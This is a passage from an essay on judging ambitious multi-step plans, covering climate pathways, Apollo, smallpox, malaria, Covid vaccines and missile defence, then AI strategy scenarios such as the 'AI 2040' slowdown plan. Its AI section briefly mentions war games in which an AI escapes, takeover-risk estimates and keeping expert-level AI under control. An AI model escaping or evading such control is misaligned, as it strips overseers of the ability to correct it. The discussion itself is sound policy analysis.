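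According to Fraunhofer ISE's *Growth of Solar Energy Underestimated*, Creutzig and colleagues expected solar to supply 30% to 50% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with 5% to 17% in earlier forecasts. Their forecast is not evidence that the earlier ones were wrong until somebody can check it.

### Testing climate pathways against history

The outcomes of climate scenarios for 2050 are not known yet, but researchers can compare the speed of change the scenarios assume with the fastest changes on record. *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline* (Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) does this for scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C. It identifies 147 episodes and pledges of fossil fuel decline in 105 countries and regions between 1960 and 2018, then analyses 43 cases in larger energy systems, which are the most relevant to the scenarios. Decline was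 faster in smaller countries and where electricity demand grew slowly. A small country can cut coal use very quickly by closing its only two coal plants, so its rate of decline is a poor guide to what India could do.

In half of the 1.5 °C scenarios, coal use in Asia falls faster than in any of the 43 cases. Vinichenko and colleagues report that the only precedents for the other half are cases where countries replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because of threats to their energy security. According to IIIEE, a research institute at Lund University, these occurred in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, when nuclear power largely replaced oil for generating electricity.

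Identifying the conditions under which countries once moved quickly is more useful than simply calling the scenarios unrealistic. A planner can then ask what might make a government today as anxious to stop burning coal as Japan was to stop burning oil.

Nobody knows how often the method raises a false alarm. Every record-breaking change lacks a precedent until it happens. A researcher could estimate the rate by going back to 1990, finding proposals that assumed a faster change than any known at the time, and counting how many succeeded. Without such a count, failing the test is a reason for doubt, but it is hard to say how much doubt is warranted.

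Warszawski and colleagues (2021) applied several limits at once to climate scenarios in *All options, not silver bullets, needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C*. Of the 414 scenarios modelled for an IPCC report on the 1.5 °C target, about 50 meet it with little or no overshoot. These rely to different degrees on five levers, including reducing energy demand and producing energy with lower emissions. The Climate Service Center's *Only few realistic scenarios remain to limit global warming to 1.5°C* reports that fewer than half of the scenarios that meet the target rest on realistic assumptions.

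Limits that each look generous can together exclude most scenarios, just as a plan made of likely steps can be unlikely to succeed. Meeting one limit can also make another harder to meet, because a scenario that relies less on one lever has to rely more on another to reach the same target.

All of the scenarios that survived use all five levers, according to *All realistic scenarios pull all five levers*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The most credible routes to this goal are therefore the ones with the most parts, and judging plans by their number of steps would rank these routes lowest. A plan with five independent steps that each have a 70% chance of success is better than a plan with a single step that has a 10% chance, because all five steps succeed 17% of the time.

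The share of surviving scenarios is not the probability of meeting the target, because modellers did not draw their scenarios at random from all possible futures. The limits on what is realistic are also expert judgments, which could be as wrong as forecasts of solar power were.

### Goals that nobody tried

The railways that the ministry didn't build illustrate the main gap in project statistics. A database of completed projects contains only what somebody approved and attempted. Suppose that donors have considered 1,000 ambitious goals over the years, with these invented results:

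| | Achievable | Not achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and attempted | 40 | 60 |
| Rejected | 90 | 810 |

A researcher with the project database sees only the first row. She finds that 60% of attempts failed and concludes that donors are too hopeful. She may be right about the goals they approved, but the donors also turned down more than twice as many achievable goals as they approved. Her database would be the same even if none of the 900 rejected goals had been achievable.

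Funders could learn how rejected proposals would have turned out by funding a few of them, chosen at random. This is practical for small research grants, but not for a twenty-year campaign in every country.

Regulation gives some indirect evidence, because a law can force companies to attempt something they would otherwise refuse. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that American companies facing a new rule have sometimes invented cheaper ways to comply than anyone expected. But they report that cases of excessive optimism were about as common, and that existing studies, with fairly small samples, found no systematic bias. They credit this better record to the regulators' technical skill and insulation from politics. It may also help that the companies could not choose only the tasks that looked easy, although regulators still choose which rules to impose.

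Forecasts that something was impossible could be another source of evidence, if researchers collected them regardless of whether they came true. Collections of famous wrong predictions are biased because they include people who said that aeroplanes would never fly and leave out people who said, correctly, that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine. Each forecast would also need a deadline, because without one it could be proved wrong but never proved right. Researchers would have to record whether anybody made a serious attempt, because if nobody tried, we can't tell whether the experts were right.

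## Case histories of programmes that needed several unprecedented achievements

Governments sometimes attempt goals that experts have called unrealistic, and the results can be compared with the experts' predictions. Three of the five programmes described here achieved their goals of landing people on the moon, eradicating smallpox and making Covid-19 vaccines within a year. The other two, the campaign to eradicate malaria and the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, failed.

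### Apollo: choosing a route to the moon

No American had been to space when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 how the United States could beat the Soviet Union there. A moon landing needed a rocket far bigger than any in existence, and a craft that could land on another world and take off again. The route NASA chose in 1962 also required two spacecraft to meet and dock in orbit around the moon, which nobody had yet done even in orbit around the earth.

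Kennedy's advisers were hopeful nonetheless. *Evaluation of Space Program*, a memorandum signed by Vice President Johnson (1961), described a landing as possible by 1966 or 1967. A day later, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun wrote in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) that the country had "an excellent chance" of getting there before the Soviets. *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* describes similar advice that put the earliest date at 1967 and the cost at about $33 billion, which was $10 billion more than NASA's projected budget for the next ten years. Von Braun had an obvious interest, since he would be building the rocket. But Kennedy did receive a goal with a date and a price, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that success scenarios are never considered.

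The argument that followed was about the route. In direct flight, the whole ship would land on the moon. In lunar-orbit rendezvous (LOR), the main ship would stay in orbit while a small lander went down and came back. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and his colleague Nicholas Golovin fought LOR for months. In July 1962 they found a table that gave it a higher chance of disaster than the alternatives. Joseph Shea, the engineer in charge of NASA's comparison, replied that the table contained an error and that other figures were too pessimistic about rendezvous. His own office's calculations gave all the routes about the same chance. In November Golovin was still surprised that NASA rated direct flight less likely to succeed than "the obviously more complicated LOR mode".

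Golovin's suspicion was natural because the rendezvous was an extra step that could fail, but it also made other steps easier. Shea (1998) explained in *Oral History Transcript* that a ship that landed whole would have needed heavy landing gear, and its engine for the trip home would have come down among rocks and dust. NASA also thought the other routes would take ten months longer and might cost another $3 billion. If NASA was right about this, counting steps would have favoured the wrong plan.

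Shea estimated that more than 700 scientists and engineers had spent a million hours comparing routes, and probably few goals have had more thought put into how to reach them.

### The estimate that NASA is said to have buried

According to a well-known story about Apollo, General Electric calculated the chance of landing a crew and bringing it home at less than 5%, and NASA then gave up such calculations. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, repeats the second half, writing that NASA's administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and cancelled the work.

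The evidence for this is thin. Jones, a NASA engineer, relies on a magazine article on the Challenger disaster, first published in 1989, about twenty years after the landings. General Electric did assess reliability for Apollo, so the story is believable, but Jones cites no report by the company. NASA's 2002 guide to risk assessment begins its version with "Legend has it" and gives neither an author nor a figure.

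Other versions contradict each other. Jones also repeats a claim that Shea's team expected thirty astronauts to die before three came back safely. That is ten crews lost for every one that survived, or about a 9% chance of survival. But Shea remembered that his group split the mission into about a hundred steps, gave each a nominal probability and multiplied them. This gave about a 30% chance of mission success and slightly less than a 1% chance of losing the crew. A hundred steps would give 30% if each worked 98.8% of the time. Shea used the numbers to compare routes rather than as a forecast, and thought the comparison was valid as long as the same step got the same number on every route.

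A document from the time is more useful than any of these memories. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives the programme's goals as a 90% chance of mission success and a 99.9% chance of bringing the crew home alive. It then combines the reliability that contractors had to achieve for each part, and gets 73% for mission success and 96% for crew survival. So even if every contractor met its contract exactly, the chance of losing the crew would be 4%, forty times the goal. NASA's own specification was also inconsistent, because its six targets for the rocket and spacecraft multiply to about 80%, while its target for the whole mission was 90%.

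These percentages are hardware requirements, not predictions, and they exclude ground equipment. But they show that in 1965 NASA was still multiplying reliabilities, and was printing unwelcome results in a report with 200 copies. *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program* (White and Hock, 1967) describes such work continuing two years later and concludes that it had helped designers. NASA may well have dropped one embarrassing calculation, but it kept making others during Apollo.

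Some of the estimates were so low because analysts used deliberately cautious figures for each subsystem, according to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001). This seems prudent for one part, but it makes the estimate for a long chain far too low. If each of a hundred steps really works 99.9% of the time, the mission succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously writes 99% for each step gets 37%. Analysts can commit this multiple-stage fallacy without being hostile to the plan.

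Jones thinks instead that the danger was real and that fear of it made engineers work extraordinarily hard. The flights can be used to test this partly. Seven crews set out to land on the moon and six did; the seventh, Apollo 13, got home after an explosion. The probability of at least six landings in seven attempts is about 0.4% if each mission had a 30% chance of landing, 40% if each had a 73% chance, and 85% if each had a 90% chance. So 30% is almost certainly too low for the finished machine, but seven flights are too few to tell whether its chance was closer to the 73% the contracts required or the 90% NASA wanted. The flights also don't show that 30% was wrong when Shea calculated it, because engineers spent the next seven years removing dangers.

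NASA's later distrust of such risk estimates did harm. Before the Challenger accident, the agency's internal estimate of the chance of a solid rocket booster failure on the space shuttle was 1 in 100,000. Jones reports that realistic estimates of the shuttle's failure rate are about 1 in 100, and two of its 135 missions killed their crews. He blames this on the decision to abandon risk analysis during Apollo, which probably gives one decision too much weight. Still, NASA should have responded to the overcautious inputs of the 1960s by improving them, and it went on to accept numbers with hardly any basis.

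### How NASA tested what it could not test enough

Golovin wanted to be 95% sure that the Saturn V rocket was 90% reliable before it carried people. If every test flight succeeds, the number needed, *N*, comes from:

0.9ᴺ = 1 − 0.95

This gives 29 flights. (Shea remembered the answer as 48, which does not follow from his equation.) At one launch every three months, the tests would have lasted seven years.

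NASA had planned about ten tests, adding stages one at a time, but settled for two. Shea and his superior George Mueller replaced the original plan with "all-up" flights, in which every stage was real from the first launch. If the first stage worked, they could test the second on the same flight. The second launch was meant to check that the first had not been, in Shea's phrase, "a random success".

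Even if both Saturn V test flights counted as successes, the rule of succession would give the third flight only a 75% chance of success, which is too low to justify launching a crew of three. In the second test, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and the third stage would not restart. NASA's engineers traced the faults on the ground, and the next Saturn V carried a crew around the moon that December.

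Their confidence therefore had to come from testing and rehearsal. According to NASA's review of why Apollo succeeded, the depth and breadth of testing was the most important factor in the spacecraft's reliability, and most of those tests took place on the ground. NASA had also rehearsed the rendezvous that Golovin distrusted. Its two-man Gemini craft met in earth orbit in 1965, and one docked with an unmanned target in 1966.

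Shea describes two decisions that made the steps less dependent on one another. He insisted that the lander be able to push the main ship, despite objections that the docking mechanism would be too weak, and this ability later saved the crew of Apollo 13. When the heat shield cracked in tests that alternated extreme heat and cold, specialists asked for a new $60 million programme. Shea asked why one side of the ship had to face the sun for thirteen hours. Rotating the ship slowly kept its temperature even, so the existing shield was good enough. A forecaster who counted inventing a new heat shield as a necessary step would have been wrong, and could hardly have known it.

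But thinking about success did not protect NASA from an obvious danger. In January 1967, a fire in a cabin filled with pure oxygen killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Jones quotes Shea recalling that he had said, in an earlier discussion, that there was no way to have a fire without a spark or a cigarette.

### Smallpox: a campaign its own leader doubted

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, at the urging of the Soviet Union, but gave the effort very little money and far less than it gave to malaria. By 1966 smallpox was still endemic in about thirty countries and infected more than ten million people a year.

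That year the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, considered a larger campaign costing the organisation $2.4 million a year. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, later recalled that the proposal passed by two votes. He also recalled that WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, thought eradication impossible because it would mean vaccinating everybody, even in the remotest parts of the Amazon. By Henderson's account, Candau wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame. This is Henderson's memory of a view he opposed, but the doubt was common. The biologist René Dubos wrote in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves, like other utopias.

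The doubters had good precedents. Early in the twentieth century, the Rockefeller Foundation had tried to eradicate hookworm and then yellow fever, but people were quickly reinfected with hookworm, and yellow fever turned out to live in jungle monkeys. A campaign in the 1950s had treated tens of millions of people for yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, without eradicating it, and malaria eradication was in trouble.

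The rule of succession, which gives 1 / (n + 2) after *n* failures, shows how much depends on which of these counts as comparable:

| Reference class in 1966 | Failures | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication campaigns that had clearly failed (hookworm, yellow fever) | 2 | 25% |
| The same, plus yaws and malaria | 4 | 17% |
| The same, plus the smallpox effort of 1959 to 1966 | 5 | 14% |
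| Campaigns against a disease with no animal host and a vaccine that gives long protection (smallpox, 1959 to 1966) | 1 | 33% |
| The same, but only if properly funded | 0 | 50% |

The last row is the most favourable and also the most suspect, because a supporter can always describe the next attempt as the first proper one. Here, though, the description is based on facts that made the task easier: smallpox had no animal host, unlike yellow fever; its rash made cases easy to recognise; and survivors were immune.

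Another reference class, national efforts to eliminate smallpox, looks much better. Many countries, including all of Europe and North America, had already succeeded. Suppose, using invented counts, that forty countries had made a serious attempt and thirty-six had succeeded. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule becomes (s + 1) / (n + 2), which gives the next country an 88% chance. But the campaign needed to succeed in all thirty countries that remained. If each has an independent 88% chance, the chance that all thirty succeed is about 2%. If all thirty instead share one unknown success rate, the chance is about 6%. With forty successes in forty attempts, the shared-rate calculation would give 58%.

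So the same history supports estimates from 2% to 58%. The low estimates wrongly treat a country's first failure as final, a mistake that can't be seen in the formula. Bangladesh had eliminated smallpox by 1970, refugees brought it back in 1972, and health workers eliminated it again.

Some of what the campaign needed was ready before it began. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive for a month in tropical heat, and a new two-pronged needle used about a quarter as much of it. Health workers also discovered that they could skip the step Candau thought impossible, vaccinating everyone. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, a team led by William Foege was short of vaccine, so it looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the disease although much of the population remained unvaccinated. The campaign adopted the method elsewhere, and its main task became finding every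 case.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the ten-year target, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Of the programmes in this section, this one best supports the claim that such plans get neglected. A feasible goal got a small budget for seven years, and people dismissed it partly because other campaigns had failed for reasons that did not apply to it.

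### Malaria: success everywhere except where it was hardest

WHO's specialists had begun the malaria programme with more confidence. When the World Health Assembly voted in 1955 to eradicate the disease, several countries had already eliminated malaria by spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. The plan was for teams to spray for a few years until transmission stopped and the remaining infections died out. Health workers would then find and treat the last cases.

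The plan depended on speed. Experts already knew that mosquitoes could become resistant to DDT, and gave this as a reason to hurry before the insecticide stopped working. The steps could undermine one another. A delay in one country meant more spraying, which bred more resistance, and falling case numbers made malaria look less urgent to the governments paying for the campaign.

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, had fewer than twenty reported malaria cases in 1963. The government stopped spraying, and surveillance was too weak to catch the disease as it returned. In 1969 there were about half a million cases. That year the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria for the time being, and told them to control it instead.

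The programme's most serious fault, visible from the start, was that it left out most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst, because nobody knew how to interrupt transmission there. Pilot projects in the African savanna later failed to stop transmission even with thorough spraying. WHO had a detailed manual for each stage of a national campaign but no account of how the whole world would become free of malaria. Writing a success scenario that had to include Nigeria would have exposed this gap in 1955.

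The programme failed to eradicate malaria worldwide, but it probably prevented a great many deaths. Malaria disappeared from Europe and from parts of Asia and the Americas, and most of those places have stayed free of it.

### Covid-19 vaccines: paying for several at once

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. No company had yet brought to market a vaccine against a human coronavirus, or one made from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for building proteins. The fastest vaccine development on record, for mumps, had taken about four years.

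In March Anthony Fauci, the best-known infectious disease official in the United States, said that a vaccine would take a year to eighteen months. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, called this "ridiculously optimistic". British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared and slightly sooner than Fauci had forecast. American regulators followed on 11 December.

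Companies usually develop a vaccine one stage at a time, so that an early failure costs little. In May 2020 the American government created Operation Warp Speed to run several stages at once. It backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before they had results. This saves time but probably wastes some money. If a factory costs $1 billion and its vaccine has a 30% chance of working, building early is worthwhile when having the doses sooner is worth more than $3.3 billion. Having them sooner was plainly worth more than that in a pandemic that was shutting down whole economies.

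The six vaccines were not fully independent, because all of them trained the immune system to attack the same "spike" protein on the virus. Suppose the spike had an 80% chance of being a good target, and each vaccine had a 40% chance of working if it was. Each vaccine alone then has a 32% chance of working. Six independent vaccines with that chance would have a 90% chance of at least one success, but sharing a target lowers this to 76%. The planners reduced the risk from manufacturing methods but accepted the risk from the target. They had some evidence that the target was good, since researchers working on related viruses had already learned how to hold the protein in a useful shape.

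Several candidates disappointed. Sanofi and GSK had to delay theirs after it produced a weak response in older people, and Merck, which was not among the six, abandoned two. A government that had relied on a single experienced manufacturer could easily have chosen Sanofi, GSK or Merck.

The campaign was much less ready for the last step, giving people the vaccine. American officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million got a dose. The federal government delivered vaccines to the states, which lacked the staff and money to give them quickly. Like the coalition's negotiators who had no nurses, the planners had put most of their effort into the step that looked hardest.

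### The Strategic Defense Initiative: an opponent who could answer

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to find out how. A full defence against the Soviet Union would have to detect thousands of missiles within minutes, destroy most of them while their engines were still burning, and tell warheads from decoys released by the missiles that got through. Computers would have to run the battle. The whole system would have to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, and its satellites would have to survive an attack.

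Opinion was divided from the beginning. Supporters compared the goal to Apollo. David Parnas, a software expert, resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 over a specific obstacle. He thought that nobody could ever trust the software to work.

The most careful assessment came from an American Physical Society study group, which had access to classified material and reviewed lasers and particle beams in 1987. It found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Supporting technologies, such as space power supplies and target tracking, needed similar improvements. The physicists estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive.

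A factor of a hundred is almost seven doublings. If performance doubled every two years (an invented rate), that would take about thirteen years for one technology, and the system needed several. The group did not say that beam weapons were impossible, and it did not review the rockets that could destroy missiles by hitting them. Some supporters of the initiative called it too pessimistic. But it gave officials a list of what was missing and how far away each item was, which a single probability could not have shown.

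Unlike Apollo, a missile shield would face an opponent that could respond. The Soviet Union could build more missiles, add decoys or shorten the missiles' engine burn time, and each American success would give it a reason to do so. American officials recognised the problem in 1985, when they adopted the rule that expanding a defence must cost less than the missiles needed to defeat it.

By 1991 the goal had shrunk to stopping a limited or accidental attack, and in 1993 the government renamed the organisation and shifted its focus to defence against shorter-range missiles. By then the programme had spent about $30 billion without deploying a shield. Some supporters credit it with pushing the Soviet Union towards arms control. Historians dispute this, and it would in any case be a different achievement from the one Reagan announced. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new shield that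 would again include interceptors in space, so the verdict on the earlier programme applies only to what it could do in its own time.

### What was visible in advance

Parallel attempts, early tests of the hardest step and a single accountable sponsor only partly distinguish the programmes that succeeded from those that failed, although planners are often advised to use them.

| Programme | Parallel attempts | Early test of the hardest step | One accountable sponsor |
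|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | On paper, until NASA chose one route | Yes, rendezvous in earth orbit | Yes |
| Smallpox | Partly, two vaccination strategies | Yes, in western Africa | Partly; each country ran its own campaign |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes, six vaccines | Yes, human trials from March 2020 | Yes for American development, no for giving the doses |
| Malaria | Few alternatives to spraying | Yes, but African pilots failed | Partly, as with smallpox |
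| Strategic Defense Initiative | Yes, many kinds of weapon | Components only | Yes |

The Strategic Defense Initiative had a single sponsor, but that wasn't enough. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, thought that managing people's skills was harder than the technology, according to NASA's *Managing the Moon Program*. That may be true of Apollo, but the Initiative needed a laser a hundred times more powerful, which no manager could have supplied. The Initiative also tried many approaches at once, which did not help because they all needed the same missing tracking systems.

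Early tests seem more useful, mainly because of how planners responded to the results. Engineers changed the Saturn V when a test went wrong, but WHO had no alternative when spraying failed in its pilot projects in Africa, and it carried on with the rest of the programme.

Whether the problem can adapt to the solution seems more important than anything in the table. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, and the Soviet Union could have built decoys. Neither the moon nor the smallpox virus adapted in a comparable way during the programmes. The coronavirus did change, but the vaccines arrived before its new variants had spread widely. Planners could have seen this difference beforehand, since experts knew about DDT resistance in 1955 and discussed Soviet countermeasures right after Reagan's speech.

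The programmes also differed in how much of the task people had already done on a smaller scale. Whole countries had eliminated smallpox with the same vaccine. No one had eliminated malaria from the African savanna or used space-based weapons to shoot down even a small salvo of missiles.

Both explanations come from looking at the results first, so they deserve some suspicion. With five cases, a feature assigned by coin toss has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all three successes and absent from both failures, or the reverse. With ten such features, the chance that at least one fits this pattern is about 48%. A better test would be to write down the two features and then apply them to programmes not used to find them, such as the campaign against polio.

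Expectations beforehand were a poor guide to how these programmes turned out. WHO's leader was too pessimistic about eradicating smallpox and its specialists were too optimistic about eradicating malaria, though Kennedy's advisers were roughly right about landing on the moon.

### Why three out of five is not a success rate

Three of these five programmes succeeded, but that 60% rate is no guide to the odds for the next one, because the cases were chosen for being famous and instructive. Suppose that only 13% of all such programmes succeed, and that people remember half of the successes but only one failure in twenty. Out of a hundred programmes, they will remember about six or seven successes and four failures. Successes then make up 60% of the remembered cases, even though 87% of the programmes failed.

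The five cases, like the databases of completed projects, leave out goals that nobody funded. The nearest thing to evidence about such goals is the first smallpox campaign, which struggled for seven years on a tiny budget before a second campaign succeeded.

To calculate a usable success rate, a researcher would need a list of programmes chosen without regard to how they ended. She could take every goal that the World Health Assembly or the American government formally adopted between two dates, keep those that required something nobody had done, and record what had happened to each by its deadline. She would have to decide what counts as unprecedented before looking up the results.

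## AI strategy: written success scenarios and their reception

AI strategy is the study of how governments and companies should prepare for AI systems that may outperform people. Researchers in the field complain more openly than most about a lack of success scenarios. People have written accounts of how advanced AI could go well, but critics have called these accounts unrealistic. Historians can check the doubts about Apollo and smallpox against what happened, but nobody can do that yet for advanced AI.

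### Short lists and one long story

The early success scenarios were brief. In 2019 the cryptographer Wei Dai posted five "success stories" on LessWrong, because AI safety researchers who seemed to share a goal often had different outcomes in mind. In one story, a single well-designed AI takes over and runs the world. In another, governments agree to hold AI back, and people use limited systems in the meantime. The first outcome requires researchers to get an AI's values exactly right, while the second depends mostly on diplomacy.

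In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and three co-authors sketched six scenarios in a post called "What success looks like". In one, alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) turns out to be easy. In others, an accident frightens governments into regulating AI, or the United States and China realise they share an interest. Two years later, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that AI governance needed a "theory of victory" (a desired end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it).

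Greenblatt (2025) compared five plans that need different amounts of political support. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Plan E is the case where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. He put the risk of AI systems taking over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

Nobody appears to have counted the field's failure and success scenarios, so the claim that success scenarios are neglected rests on impressions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, claims in *Introducing Plan A* that nobody has a plan for AI that turns out to be as powerful as its builders expect. He helped write the plan he was introducing, so he had a reason to judge the alternatives inadequate. The lists above show that short success scenarios have existed for years, but long ones that explain who does what, and when, seem to be rare.

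A researcher could do a count by collecting every scenario that a fixed set of institutes published over five years and having two readers classify each one independently. She would need a rule for documents like Greenblatt's, which describes both good and bad futures. She would also have to decide whether to count documents or pages, since six hopeful sketches might be shorter than one detailed catastrophe.

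### What Plan A needs

The most detailed success scenario so far is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in July 2026 after about a year of work. Its recommended course, Plan A, would delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people at practically everything) from 2030 to 2040. The six authors include Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit.

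Plan A needs at least eight things to happen:

1. An American president decides to seek a joint slowdown. In the story, this happens in 2029.
2. China accepts, although neither government trusts the other.
3. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and find nearly all the existing ones.
4. Each government can check what the other's data centres are doing.
5. AI companies publish almost all of their research, including how they train their models.
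6. The agreement lasts about ten years, through at least two American presidential elections.
7. Regulators keep AI systems as capable as top human experts under control while researchers put them to work.
8. With the help of those systems, researchers solve alignment before the agreement collapses.

The third step is easier than it sounds, because only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% helps set the deadline for the eighth step. The authors calculate that a government secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

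Some of the steps have substitutes. Inspectors would ideally use monitoring devices that nobody has yet built at scale. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says the plan could start without them. Each country could send people to the other's data centres to confirm by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. This would be very expensive, because the chips would earn nothing until the devices were ready. He thinks a crash programme could build the devices in six to eighteen months. A forecaster who treated them as essential would therefore underestimate the plan's chances.

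A single event could also make the first five steps more likely and the last one less likely. A frightening accident could persuade an American president to seek a deal, China to accept it and companies to open their laboratories. But an accident serious enough to do this might come so late that little time remained for alignment research. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped.

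### A recommendation that its authors think unlikely

The same organisation had published *AI 2027* a year earlier, in April 2025. *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and stated that it was not a recommendation. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action instead. Alexander explains that it assumes America makes only good decisions, but that every other country behaves as its authors expected, including by trying to cheat.

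Because the authors assume that an American president would propose such a deal, a reader who objects that none would is disputing their premise, not a prediction. The objection that China would refuse does dispute a prediction.

The boundary between recommendation and forecast is not always clear, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained after helping to improve the drafts. Kokotajlo accepts some of the blame. His rule is that the main proposals are recommendations and everything else is a forecast of what would follow, but he admits that some cases fall in between. For example, in the story, AI makes America so rich that the government pays every citizen a large dividend and gives foreigners much less. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid. They chose the unequal split because they thought it realistic, but they would prefer equal payments in the long run.

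According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide written with the help of AI, reports 3% to 15% from one of the scenario's supplements. The ranges may differ because "something like it" covers more outcomes, or because the authors changed their minds. Kokotajlo discussed why he had already revised his own estimate on a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare.

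A total chance of 5% to 20% can still mean that each step is more likely than not to succeed. If adopting the plan means achieving the first five steps on the list, a 5% total corresponds to an average chance of about 55% for each step, given the ones before, and a 20% total to about 72%. The authors did not reach their figures this way.

These figures are only for adoption. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. The chance that they adopt it and avoid catastrophe would then be about 4% to 17% (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85). In political philosophers' terms, the plan is fairly feasible but unlikely to be tried.

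Hamamoto's guide also gives estimates for the alternatives:

| Plan | Chance of happening (range across five authors) | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (one author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 8–15% | 50% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

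The last column comes from Eli Lifland, who according to Hamamoto is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. If they are roughly right, the low odds of Plan A are a poor reason to ignore it. Work that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or almost half a percentage point, which is a large gain when the outcome affects everyone alive.

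But the authors supplied both columns, and the second matters more to the argument. Someone who thinks people would avoid a takeover 99% of the time under Plan D would gain almost nothing from Plan A and could lose a lot.

### Critics who see no threat

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He called disbelief in superintelligence the strongest and loudest objection. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin, and described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that steeply diminishing returns make a sudden explosion of AI research improbable. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thought companies would keep improving safety anyway, because customers want AI systems that do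 as they are told.

Mowshowitz replies that anyone who rejects the premise should oppose the plan and say so. This is a fair answer to Lee. It also means that much of the criticism is unrelated to how people judge long plans. If a critic thinks a disease is harmless, his refusal to fund its eradication doesn't show whether he neglects success scenarios.

Tabarrok's argument is different, because he could make it while accepting that very capable AI is coming. He asked what researchers could have learned about making today's models safe if companies had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, the project's lead author, answered that the plan does not involve pausing now. Companies would keep building better systems until these matched top human experts, then pause while researchers used them. But Tabarrok pointed out that the plan's first principle is "Buy Time". Both were right, since companies would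 develop AI more slowly than they could but would not stop for most of the decade.

Some readers asked what happens if the authors are wrong about the speed of progress. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one worried that the plan would delay useful inventions for no reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A is worth 10 units if superintelligence is close and costs 5 units if it isn't. The plan is then worthwhile only if the chance that superintelligence is close, *q*, satisfies:

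10 × q > 5 × (1 − q)

This requires *q* to be above one third. A person who gives superintelligence a 20% chance this decade should therefore reject the plan, even though she takes the danger seriously.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he didn't know which of these worlds he was living in. He proposed that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered pandemic. If enough of them occurred by a certain date, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and worriers expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people in the field have ignored many earlier red lines. His doubt is reasonable if the agreement is informal. A law that took effect automatically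 would be harder to ignore, but legislators would have to pass it first.

Some people who might otherwise have considered the scenario's politics objected to its economics. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario could include this. Mowshowitz also finds the growth figures too optimistic, but thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. He is probably right, because inspecting data centres does not depend on a particular growth rate. But a long success scenario contains many such forecasts, and a reader who finds one absurd may stop trusting the rest.

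### Critics who think nobody would agree

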